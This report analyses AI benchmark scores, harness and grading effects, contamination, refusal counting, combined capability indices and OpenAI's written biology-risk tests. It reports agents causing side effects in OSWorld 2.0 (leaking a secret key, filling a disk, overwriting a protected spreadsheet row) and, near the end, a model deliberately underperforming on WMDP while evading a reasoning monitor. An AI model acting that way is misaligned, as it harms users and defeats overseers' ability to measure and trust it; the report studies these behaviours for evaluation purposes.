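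Larger tasks may expose weaknesses that smaller ones don't, or Cognition's training may have suited the older tests unusually well. The published scores don't show whether either explanation is correct. Cognition published a comparison in which its own model came last of six, which makes it less likely that the new version was designed to favour that model.

### Fable 5.2 and its rivals on longer technical work

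Anthropic's November table has three rows for coding and computational science. Fable 5.2 leads all of them.

| | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 45.5% | 32.4% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 56.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 52.6% |

The FrontierCode figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra match those Cognition published two weeks earlier. Gemini 4 Carbon's figure is for medium effort, so the model might come closer to GPT-6 Astra, or even pass it, at a higher setting. Fable 5.2 scored 6.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which means that it more often produced code a maintainer would merge, or that its mergeable code was better. Fable 5.2 earned slightly less than half of the available points.

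FrontierSWE, from the company Proximal, tests whether a model can keep a long project going. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each. They include training a weather-forecasting model, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and rewriting git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, in another programming language. On the public leaderboard, every model runs in the same simple harness at its maximum effort and attempts each task five times, which removes some of the doubt about comparing models in different products.

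Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reported that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task on the benchmark's first version and failed almost every task. Version 2 scores each attempt from 0 to 100%, so Fable 5.2 could have scored 69.9% by completing most of nearly every task rather than by finishing seven in ten. Its 4.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals about one and a half of the 34 tasks, and a different choice of tasks could plausibly reverse it.

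Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, so Fable 5.2's lead of 6.5 points amounts to between four and five tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of scientists' computing work, the margin of error on a score near 70% would be about 11 points either way. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both models attempted the same tasks, but the lead still isn't decisive. The 22-point improvement on Fable 5.1 is much harder to attribute to chance. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, only half a task more than Fable 5.2, so the stricter safeguards hardly affected results on this benchmark.

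Writing a patch that a maintainer would accept takes different skills from running a long analysis. Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6 Astra on the science tasks and by 3.2 points on FrontierSWE, but beats it by 2.7 points on FrontierCode.

### Working through the screen

A programmer can do nearly everything by typing commands, but most office workers use programs with windows, menus and buttons, so a model must be able to operate those too to help them. Researchers at XLANG Lab, at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024 to test this ability.

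One task starts with a picture open in GIMP, a free image editor. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction to fill the background layer with green without changing the object in front of it. It responds with a short piece of code that moves the mouse, clicks or presses keys. For instance, it might first click on the background layer, then check a new screenshot to confirm the selection before choosing a colour. The shortest solution takes six actions, the median for the benchmark. When the model stops, a program checks whether the machine has reached the target state, regardless of the steps the model took.

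According to the *OSWorld* benchmark's website, people completed 72.36% of the original tasks and the best model at the time completed 12.24%. The people were college students, who typically needed about two minutes per task. Some of the software was probably new to them, and some of the tasks were ambiguous or broken, so a person could score higher than 72%.

XLANG Lab corrected most of the instructions and checking programs in July 2025 and called the result OSWorld-Verified. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had scored 85.4% on it and Mythos 5 85.0%, a difference of one or two tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed a specialised agent at 90.2% in August. All of these scores are well above the human baseline, but that baseline comes from students who worked on the uncorrected version.

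Epoch AI audited the corrected benchmark. One researcher inspected all 361 tasks in the usual version, which leaves out eight that need a Google account, and another reviewed a sample. They found that many tasks need little use of the screen:

- about 15% need only a terminal
- in another 30%, the model can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short programs.

An example of the second kind is a request to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with the values above them. A person would do this with the mouse and menus, but a model can write a few lines of code that edit the file. This is a legitimate solution, but it means that a model can improve its OSWorld score by becoming a better programmer, without getting better at finding buttons on a screen.

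About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. Some checks were too strict. One task asked for rental cars between two dates, but the program also required a noon pick-up, which was not in the instruction. Other checks were too lax. When a task asked to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet, the program would accept 10% of normal size. Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites and could become impossible when a site changes. XLANG Lab had also rewritten about 10% of the instructions since the July 2025 update, so scores from different months may not be for quite the same test. With this many faults, a score around 90% is probably close to the maximum.

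### Longer office tasks and partial credit

XLANG Lab's replacement, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. The benchmark uses its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so changes to real websites can't break the tasks. In one task, the model has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, finds the receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and recovers the employee's details from an old report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should do.

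OSWorld 2.0 has an average of 27 checkpoints per task and produces two scores. The binary score is the share of tasks on which the model met every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it met, so a model that gets one field wrong after an hour's work scores higher than one that does nothing. In June, Opus 4.8 had the best results, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5%. No model finished any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than about two and three-quarter hours. Running Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or nearly $8,000 for the whole benchmark.

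The models could usually operate the programs. They failed more often because they lost track of a requirement, missed a message that arrived halfway through or guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. The models also failed some tasks that people find easy. In one travel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen, and its close button has moved by the time the model has studied the screenshot and clicked.

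Anthropic's November table uses a later version, OSWorld 2.1, in a row labelled "offline set, partial". Fable 5.2 scores highest (89.3%), followed by Opus 5.5 (87.2%), Fable 5.1 (83.5%), Gemini 4 Carbon (81.5%) and GPT-6 Astra (79.5%). "Partial" probably refers to the partial score, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* defines as the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied per task. The rise from Opus 4.8's 54.8% in June reflects both real progress and a change in the test, and the table does not show how version 2.1 differs from 2.0 or which tasks the offline set contains.

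If that reading is right, 89.3% does not measure the share of tasks that Fable 5.2 completed. A model could score 89% by finishing 89% of the tasks and passing no checkpoints on the rest, or by missing three of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task and finishing none. An employer would find the first model far more useful, because somebody would have to find and correct the second model's three mistakes on every task. The June results suggest how much partial scores can differ from completion rates. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks (18.2% against 13.0%).

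### Side effects and vague requests

To pass one of these checks, a model must turn an instruction into a working result in real software without anyone correcting it. This is much closer to paid work than answering an exam question is. But the program usually checks only the finished product, not what else the model did while producing it.

XLANG Lab and its collaborators added checks for harmful side effects to some of their tasks. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site as instructed, but included a secret key left in one of the files. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, filling the disk. A third kept force-quitting an office program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

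Across all 108 tasks, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the user interface in about a third of attempts and extracted hidden information from an application in about 14%. Some of this is harmless, like editing a spreadsheet with code, but it can be risky because an application's interface often contains protections that the underlying file does not. On a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. The benchmark's designers had written a check that detected this mistake, but in an ordinary office it might go unnoticed for weeks.

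Vague requests are harder to test, because a program can only check a result that somebody has defined in advance. OpenAI's auditors counted an underspecified description as a fault in SWE-bench Pro, which is fair when a hidden test expects one particular answer. Yet people often give each other underspecified instructions. One OSWorld task requires the model to align text boxes on three slides, and Epoch AI's two researchers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough to follow. A good assistant would make a sensible guess or ask. In OSWorld 2.0, the model can question a simulated user, another AI model with a limited set of facts. On a task involving a visa document, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application instead of asking for the missing financial evidence. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether a model asks for information when it should.

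## Why one model gets different scores, and how scores are combined

Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 74.6% to 82.7% in June 2026, although the model was the same. Buntz (2026), in *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5*, traced the rise to a change of harness. An eight-point rise is large for this test, on which Mythos 5, then Anthropic's best model, led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by less than five points.

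The machine, the grader, the effort setting and the safeguards can also change a score, and some of these effects are larger than the difference between two competing models' scores.

### Harnesses and tools

The old harness, Terminus-2, types the model's commands into a terminal session and waits for them to finish. Anthropic found that at xhigh effort it produced 2.7 times as many timeouts as its replacement, mini-SWE-agent. An attempt that runs out of time usually fails, even if the model was close to a solution. The new runs also gave each task up to three times its standard memory. If the old runs allowed less, some of the eight points came from the extra memory.

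Changing the harness doesn't always matter. GPT-5.5 scored 83% when Anthropic ran it in mini-SWE-agent and 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex.

Some harnesses let several copies of a model work together. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% alone and 93.3% when a lead copy could start helpers and give them parts of the search. Working together used more tokens, so a customer would pay more for the higher score.

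Tools can affect scores even more. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Anthropic reported in September that Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and analyse it with code. Opus 5 rose from 29.6% to 83.0%, so the tools cut the gap between the two models from 13 points to about three. Anthropic's November table gives only the no-tools scores, which probably exaggerate the differences a customer with tools would notice.

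### The machine, the tasks and the grader

Terminal-Bench tasks run in containers, which are isolated environments with a fixed allowance of memory. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in November 2025, tight allowances made as many as 13% of results unreliable, mostly because containers ran out of memory. Doubling the allowance after such a failure brought these errors below 1%. Version 4.0 of the benchmark gives every model more time and gives a few tasks more memory, and Anthropic found that the choice of harness affected results less on this version.

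For the June results on OSWorld, which tests how well a model works through a screen, Anthropic made two changes at once. It fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on a screenshot, which had malfunctioned when the model sent several actions together. It also raised the limit on what the model could write in one turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. A footnote attributes a change in Mythos Preview's score to these two changes, but it doesn't separate their effects or give the old score. A reader who had the old score could easily have mistaken the difference for progress in the model.

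Faulty tasks can hide a real difference between models. In the airline part of τ²-bench, a customer-service test from the company Sierra, the model must follow a policy that forbids changes to basic economy bookings. The policy did let passengers upgrade their cabin, and bookings in the higher cabin could be changed, so Opus 4.5 offered customers the upgrade first. The grader accepted only a refusal and marked this wrong. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected these loopholes and other errors, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

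When another AI model grades the answers, as on Humanity's Last Exam, the grader's instructions can change the score. In the same November card, Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers to a web-research benchmark using different grader instructions, and the score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%. The choice of grading model can matter far more, shifting scores by 10 to 25 points on DRACO, a benchmark of long research reports. The ranking of the systems stays the same, so DRACO scores are useful for comparing models under one grader, but there is little use in comparing scores from different documents.

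### Effort

Models usually score higher when they reason more. On CursorBench, a coding test run by the company behind the Cursor editor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at max. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at max. Fable 5.1 led by about six points when both models ran at max, and by less than one point when it ran at medium. But at medium it cost $3.53 per task, compared with $5.69 for GPT-5.6 Sol at max. A buyer on a budget would probably care more about the comparison with Fable 5.1 at medium.

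On FrontierCode 1.1, however, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more of the programming problems but also made more small, unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file. FrontierCode fails any patch that touches files outside the task, so the score fell. The older Fable 5 kept improving with effort. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 at low and medium effort and lower at every higher setting.

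### When a lead of two points means nothing

A model doesn't always solve the same task twice, so testers repeat each task and average the results. The simplest estimate of the remaining error treats every attempt as an independent coin toss. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* attempts, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the model's true rate will usually lie within two standard errors of its score.

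For example, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with two limits on reasoning. The model scored 59.27% over 1,335 attempts with a limit of 128,000 tokens, and 57.76% over 2,225 attempts with a limit of 64,000. Anthropic gave errors of 1.34 and 1.05 points, which match the formula exactly. The scores differ by 1.5 points, but the error on that difference is √(1.34² + 1.05²), or 1.7 points, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect. Anthropic reported the higher score in its summary table, and choosing the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate a model's ability slightly.

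Most published scores are based on fewer attempts than that. In June, Anthropic ran each model five times on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, for 445 attempts per model. For two models scoring near 83%, the formula gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference between their scores, so a lead of less than five points, such as Fable 5's 1.6-point lead over Opus 4.8, could be chance. Each model would need about 2,800 attempts for a two-point lead to be convincing.

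The formula overstates the noise between runs on a fixed set of tasks, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. It also ignores the noise that comes from the choice of tasks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points even with 700 or more attempts per model. Each model solved two-thirds of the 70 tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Running those tasks again adds little information, so only adding more tasks would reduce the error much.

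Comparing different testers' scores for the same model is a more direct check. The second score for each model below comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard, except for GPT-5.5's, which comes from a rerun by Harbor, the leaderboard's maintainer.

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's run | Other run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 83% | 81% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Opus 5 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
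| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% |

The testers used the same harness for both scores in each pair, yet the scores differ by up to 3.3 points. On the science tasks, Opus 5 led Fable 5 by 4.3 points in one set of runs and by 8.6 in the other, so neither set gives a reliable estimate of the size of its lead. A two-point gap between rival models on any of these tests is well within the difference that can occur between two runs of the same model.

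### Searching the training data for test questions

Repeating a test doesn't remove the effect of contamination, since a model that has memorised an answer will give it every time. Developers therefore try to remove test questions before training. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used several filters:

- It deleted any document that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, which works best for multiple-choice tests.
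- For longer questions, it broke the text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and dropped any document that shared more than 40% of its runs with a test.
- It removed files containing a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that some benchmark designers add so that developers can find and exclude their material.

Staff then manually searched the remaining data for fragments of questions and answers. They found little contamination for many benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. But rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, had passed the filters, along with official solutions and answers written by other models. The first two filters miss text whose wording or formatting has changed, and a canary string works only if it is copied along with the material.

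Anthropic published one answer that shows the memorisation. The problem was to find a probability involving a random subset of the 15 divisors of 2025, write it as a fraction in lowest terms, and add the numerator and denominator. Opus 4.5 subtracted one case too many and got 27,903/32,768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct answer. The correct fraction is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128.

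Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, can go unnoticed when the model's working is correct, and many benchmarks grade only the final answer. Even when testers find a question in the training data, they can't tell how much it raised the score, since the model might have solved the problem anyway. This makes contamination harder to correct for than a bad harness. Testers can replace a harness and run the model again, but they can't easily remove what the model learned from the test questions.

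### Counting refusals and fallbacks

When a safeguard interrupts a test, the testers have to decide how to count the attempt, and their decision can change the score. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests models from many developers, ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 ready to take over flagged requests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 tasks, a total that probably counts three attempts at each of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

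Fable 5.1 scored 85.02%, or 227 passes, under the usual grading. When Vals AI counted every attempt with a fallback as a failure, the score fell to 79.03%, or 211 passes, so 16 of the 23 attempts with a fallback had passed under the usual grading.

For most buyers the higher figure is the right one, because it reflects what the product delivers, whichever model did the work. However, customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models must configure the fallback themselves. Those who haven't will get a refusal where the fallback would have answered, and should expect a score closer to 79%.

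A risk assessor wants to know what the underlying model could do if somebody got past the safeguards, and neither figure measures that. Leaving out the 23 attempts gives 86.5%, but the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. Testing the model with looser safeguards is better. In June, Fable 5 scored 84.3% on this benchmark, with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of attempts. Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5, which is the same model with looser safeguards. The gap is only 3.7 points despite the many handovers, mainly because Opus 4.8 is also good at these tasks.

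The fallback does less well on SRE Bench, which tests site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Its tasks evidently resemble hacking closely enough to trigger the filters, and a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262. Vals AI reported a score of 22.90% with those tasks graded normally and 10.69% with them counted as failures. These percentages imply that 32 of the 195 passed, or 16%, compared with 28 of the other 67, or 42%. For an engineer choosing a model for this work, the relevant score is 22.90%, not the 42% on tasks Fable 5.1 was allowed to finish.

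Vals AI's rule for the lower score can understate a model's ability when the fallback does very little. When Anthropic tested teams of agents on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild existing programs, a fallback model took at least one turn in 72% of the runs but under 1% of all turns. Counting those runs as failures would cap the score at 28%, even though Fable 5.1 did nearly all the work.

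When a model refuses a question outright, no second model answers in its place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, got six wrong and refused 16. Its score is 63% if refusals count as wrong, which is below the 80% threshold, and 86% if they are excluded, which is above it.

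| How refusals count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| Left out | 38 of 44 | 86% |
| As right | 54 of 60 | 90% |

The same answers score 63% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if the score is adjusted for refusals, which puts the model either well below the 80% threshold or clearly above it. A biologist thinking of buying access should count refusals as wrong, because a refused question is no help in the laboratory. For a risk assessor, 63% would be dangerously reassuring, because it partly reflects how often the model refuses, and a malicious user would try to get around those refusals. The adjusted score is more useful to the assessor, who could have ruled out a pass without further testing if even that score had fallen below 80%.

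Leaving out the refusals means assuming that Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. That may be wrong, since the refused questions were presumably the ones that looked most dangerous. But the assumption would have to be badly wrong to change the outcome. Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach 80%, so it would have had to get only ten of the 16 refused questions right. That is 63%, compared with 86% on the questions it answered. An assessor should assume that the model passes unless a test of the helpful-only version shows otherwise.

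### Putting different tests on one scale

Developers and outside researchers also combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. They can't just average the published scores, because models take different tests, and 50% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the tests' difficulty and the models' capability together. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind funded the work.

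Their method resembles the statistics behind some school exams. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score is the logistic function of *a*(*C* − *D*):

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With *a* = 1, the scores above that point rise like this:

| *C* − *D* | Expected score |
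|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Each row adds the same amount of capability, but the gains in score shrink from 23 points to 15 and then to 7. Steady progress can therefore look like a slowdown when a benchmark is close to saturation. Going from 90% to 95% takes nearly twice as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%. The curve is steeper, with a larger *a*, when the tasks in a benchmark are about equally hard, because a model then starts to solve most of them at around the same time.

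The method can compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose that model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one, with *a* = 1 for both benchmarks. A third model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The third model's capability therefore equals the easy benchmark's difficulty and is one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is one unit harder. Model A's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and model B's equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, so the two models are equally capable.

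Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. They dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, which provided too little overlap. A computer then adjusted the values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* leaves the predictions unchanged. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to zero and its steepness to one. On that scale GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 a year.

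There is some evidence that the combined score is meaningful. It predicted fairly well the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by the time a person needs. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks with enough data to check. The method is less reliable for the newest and hardest tests. Hardly any model had scored well on those, and Ho and colleagues think the method made them look harder than they are.

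### Three published indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, and rescales the results. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, where the harness often varies from model to model. An eight-point harness effect like the one for Opus 4.8 can therefore influence the index, although less so when a model has scores from many tests.

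Anthropic uses the same method with its own internal results. This probably makes the conditions more uniform, but outsiders can't check most of the inputs, and the values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. In September, Anthropic gave these estimates:

| Model | Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |
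| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |

Anthropic calculated the intervals by recomputing the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. An interval shows how much a model's position depends on which benchmarks are included. Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1.25 points, but its own interval is almost 11 points wide. Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ, because changing the benchmarks may move both scores in the same direction. However, the index is far less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Anthropic uses it mainly to judge whether progress is speeding up, which depends more on the trend over many models than on the order of the last three.

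The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler because it gives every model the same tests and weights them without estimating their difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, including FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.0, AA-Briefcase and a version of Humanity's Last Exam. With the default fallback on, Fable 5.2 scored 65, the highest of any model.

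When the tests in this kind of index become too easy, replacing them resets the scale. In June, Buntz reported a score of 65 for Fable 5 on an earlier version of the same index. Fable 5.2 has the same score on the newer version, but it beats its predecessors by wide margins on several of the tests. The method of Ho and colleagues keeps the scale consistent by linking old and new tests through the results of models that have taken both.

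### What a single number hides

Two models with the same total can be good at different things. In Anthropic's November table, Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on computer use by 87.2% to 79.5% but loses on reading charts by 64.4% to 71.0%. Their averages over the two tests are nearly equal, at 75.8% and 75.3%. If the chart test counted double, Astra would lead by almost two points. Whoever combines the scores has to choose the weights, and no single set of weights suits every user.

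Estimating difficulty doesn't solve this, because Ho and colleagues' method assumes that one number can describe a model. They acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard these results as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images.

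Mythos 5.1 has the highest index value of any Anthropic model in the September card, but it scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of past faults in Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for that kind of work, and the company suspects that a quirk of the test explains the lower score.

An average is the wrong measure of misuse risk, because a model could gain a dangerous ability in biology while its overall score hardly changed. None of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index is devoted to biology. An assessor needs separate biology results, with the safeguards off or refusals counted as correct answers.

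## Written tests of laboratory biology

A person with a basic science education can follow a published laboratory procedure exactly and still get no usable result. Working biologists know which steps tolerate a small mistake and what a failing sample looks like, and they mostly learned this at the bench or from colleagues. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for a beginner who wants to create a known biological threat is a lack of this tacit knowledge and of troubleshooting skill, the ability to work out why an experiment failed and fix it. If so, a model that gives good advice on both removes part of the obstacle. Developers can check for good advice with written questions, which are cheap, quick and safe.

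OpenAI runs four tests of this kind to help decide whether a model has reached its High threshold. It also considers specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, assessments by outside organisations and earlier studies of people working in laboratories. OpenAI uses the biology results to assess both biological and chemical threats because it regards biological threats as potentially more severe.

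### The four tests behind OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test, based on how well human experts did. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the threshold on two tests, and on a third only when refusals were counted as correct answers.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Refusal-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
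| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Virologists who had doctorates or were close to finishing them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question describes a laboratory scenario in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

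SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. Scores are low partly because a question counts as correct only if the test-taker judges every statement in it correctly. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly would get only about 22% of six-statement questions right, if the judgements are independent. Astra's 55.8% would correspond to judging about 91% of statements correctly. Astra's score is two and a half times the virologists' average, but this exaggerates the difference in knowledge. OpenAI's threshold of 31% is its estimate for a virologist at the 80th percentile of the group.

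FutureHouse originally wrote ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test. For each question, it took a commonly used published protocol (a written laboratory procedure), introduced a glaring error and described the result of carrying it out. The test-taker has to work out how to fix the protocol. OpenAI removed the answer options from 108 questions, so the model has to write a short answer, as it would for a real user. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test, and the threshold is their 80th-percentile score of 54%. Astra scored about nine questions below the threshold, even with its refusals counted as correct.

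For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps. They then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduced a subtle or realistic mistake, such as poor technique in blending a sample, and described the failed result. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more took the test to provide a baseline.

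Thresholds based on such small groups are imprecise. The 80th percentile of 19 scientists depends on about the top four scores, and the 80th percentile of 12 depends on the top two or three. A few stronger recruits could have raised the TroubleshootingBench threshold by several points, though Astra's 12-point margin leaves some room for that.

OpenAI built the tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Its questions have four options each and cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat. The questions are meant to be obscure to outsiders. Some require knowing people in the field or tracking down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers, and others should be answerable only by people who have tried the procedure themselves. OpenAI and Gryphon have never published the questions, so a model is unlikely to have memorised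 the answers.

The 80% threshold on this test is a consensus score, which treats the experts' most common answer to each question as the group's answer. A group usually outscores most of its members because the other members outvote individual mistakes, so this threshold is probably harder to reach than an 80th-percentile score. Astra refused many of the questions but answered most of the rest correctly.

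That result is surprising, because language models learn mostly from text and people supposedly can't get this knowledge from reading. Somebody may have written the answers down, in a thesis or on a forum. Or a model with a good general grasp of biology may be able to recognise the right answer among four options without already knowing it. The first explanation would be more worrying, because a model that knows the answers could give them to a beginner who has no list of options to offer.

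### Published and unpublished protocols

Astra scored 41.4% on ProtocolQA, which uses published protocols, and 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which uses private ones. A model trained on published papers might be expected to do better on the published protocols. The experts' 80th-percentile score was higher on ProtocolQA (54%) than on TroubleshootingBench (36.4%), a larger gap than Astra's.

The pattern in the experts' results is easy to explain. The protocols in ProtocolQA are common, so many of the 19 scientists had probably run something similar, and the errors are glaring. TroubleshootingBench has subtler errors in other people's personal procedures from four fields. Few people have bench experience in all four, while a model's training data covers all of them.

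Astra's lower score on ProtocolQA is harder to explain, and OpenAI offers no explanation. The format may be partly responsible. FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice, and without the options, a question may have several sensible fixes to the protocol when the answer key has only one. TroubleshootingBench was designed for short answers. But a narrow answer key should have lowered the experts' scores too, unless people with similar training tend to think of the same fix.

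Astra did not do best on the published protocols, which counts against the idea that it passes these tests by reciting memorised papers. The TroubleshootingBench result is also more relevant to OpenAI's hypothesis, which is about knowledge that doesn't appear in print.

### Why OpenAI may retire two of the tests

OpenAI is considering dropping the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because it thinks they may be saturated. This is plausible for the tacit-knowledge test, since earlier models had similar scores after the same adjustment and Astra got only six answers wrong. It is less obvious for TroubleshootingBench, where Astra got barely half the questions right. The highest achievable score there may be well below 100%, because competent scientists can diagnose the same failed experiment differently and the answer key contains only one diagnosis. OpenAI has not published an estimate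 of that maximum.

A test can also stop being useful as a warning long before scores reach a ceiling, because once every new flagship model passes, another pass doesn't change the decision. The refusal-adjusted scores don't track progress well either. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, which raised its adjusted scores sharply. OpenAI attributes these jumps mostly to safety training rather than to greater ability in biology.

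Eight weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI still included TroubleshootingBench among the tests in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and again placed the company's new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that results on the High tests had "regressed slightly" and worried that the model might have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

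This worry has some basis. OpenAI told the earlier GPT-6 Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of those by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But this experiment shows only that Astra can hide its ability when told to. A slight fall between two models could just as easily come from chance or a change in how often the model refuses. It would matter more if a model that had failed all four tests were about to be released with weaker safeguards.

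### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic used a similar set of tests for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, including long virology tasks, virology questions with images, and questions about weapons knowledge. It also used LAB-Bench, a FutureHouse collection that includes ProtocolQA and covers skills such as searching the literature and reading figures. Alongside these tests, Anthropic ran trials of people using the model and had experts probe it.

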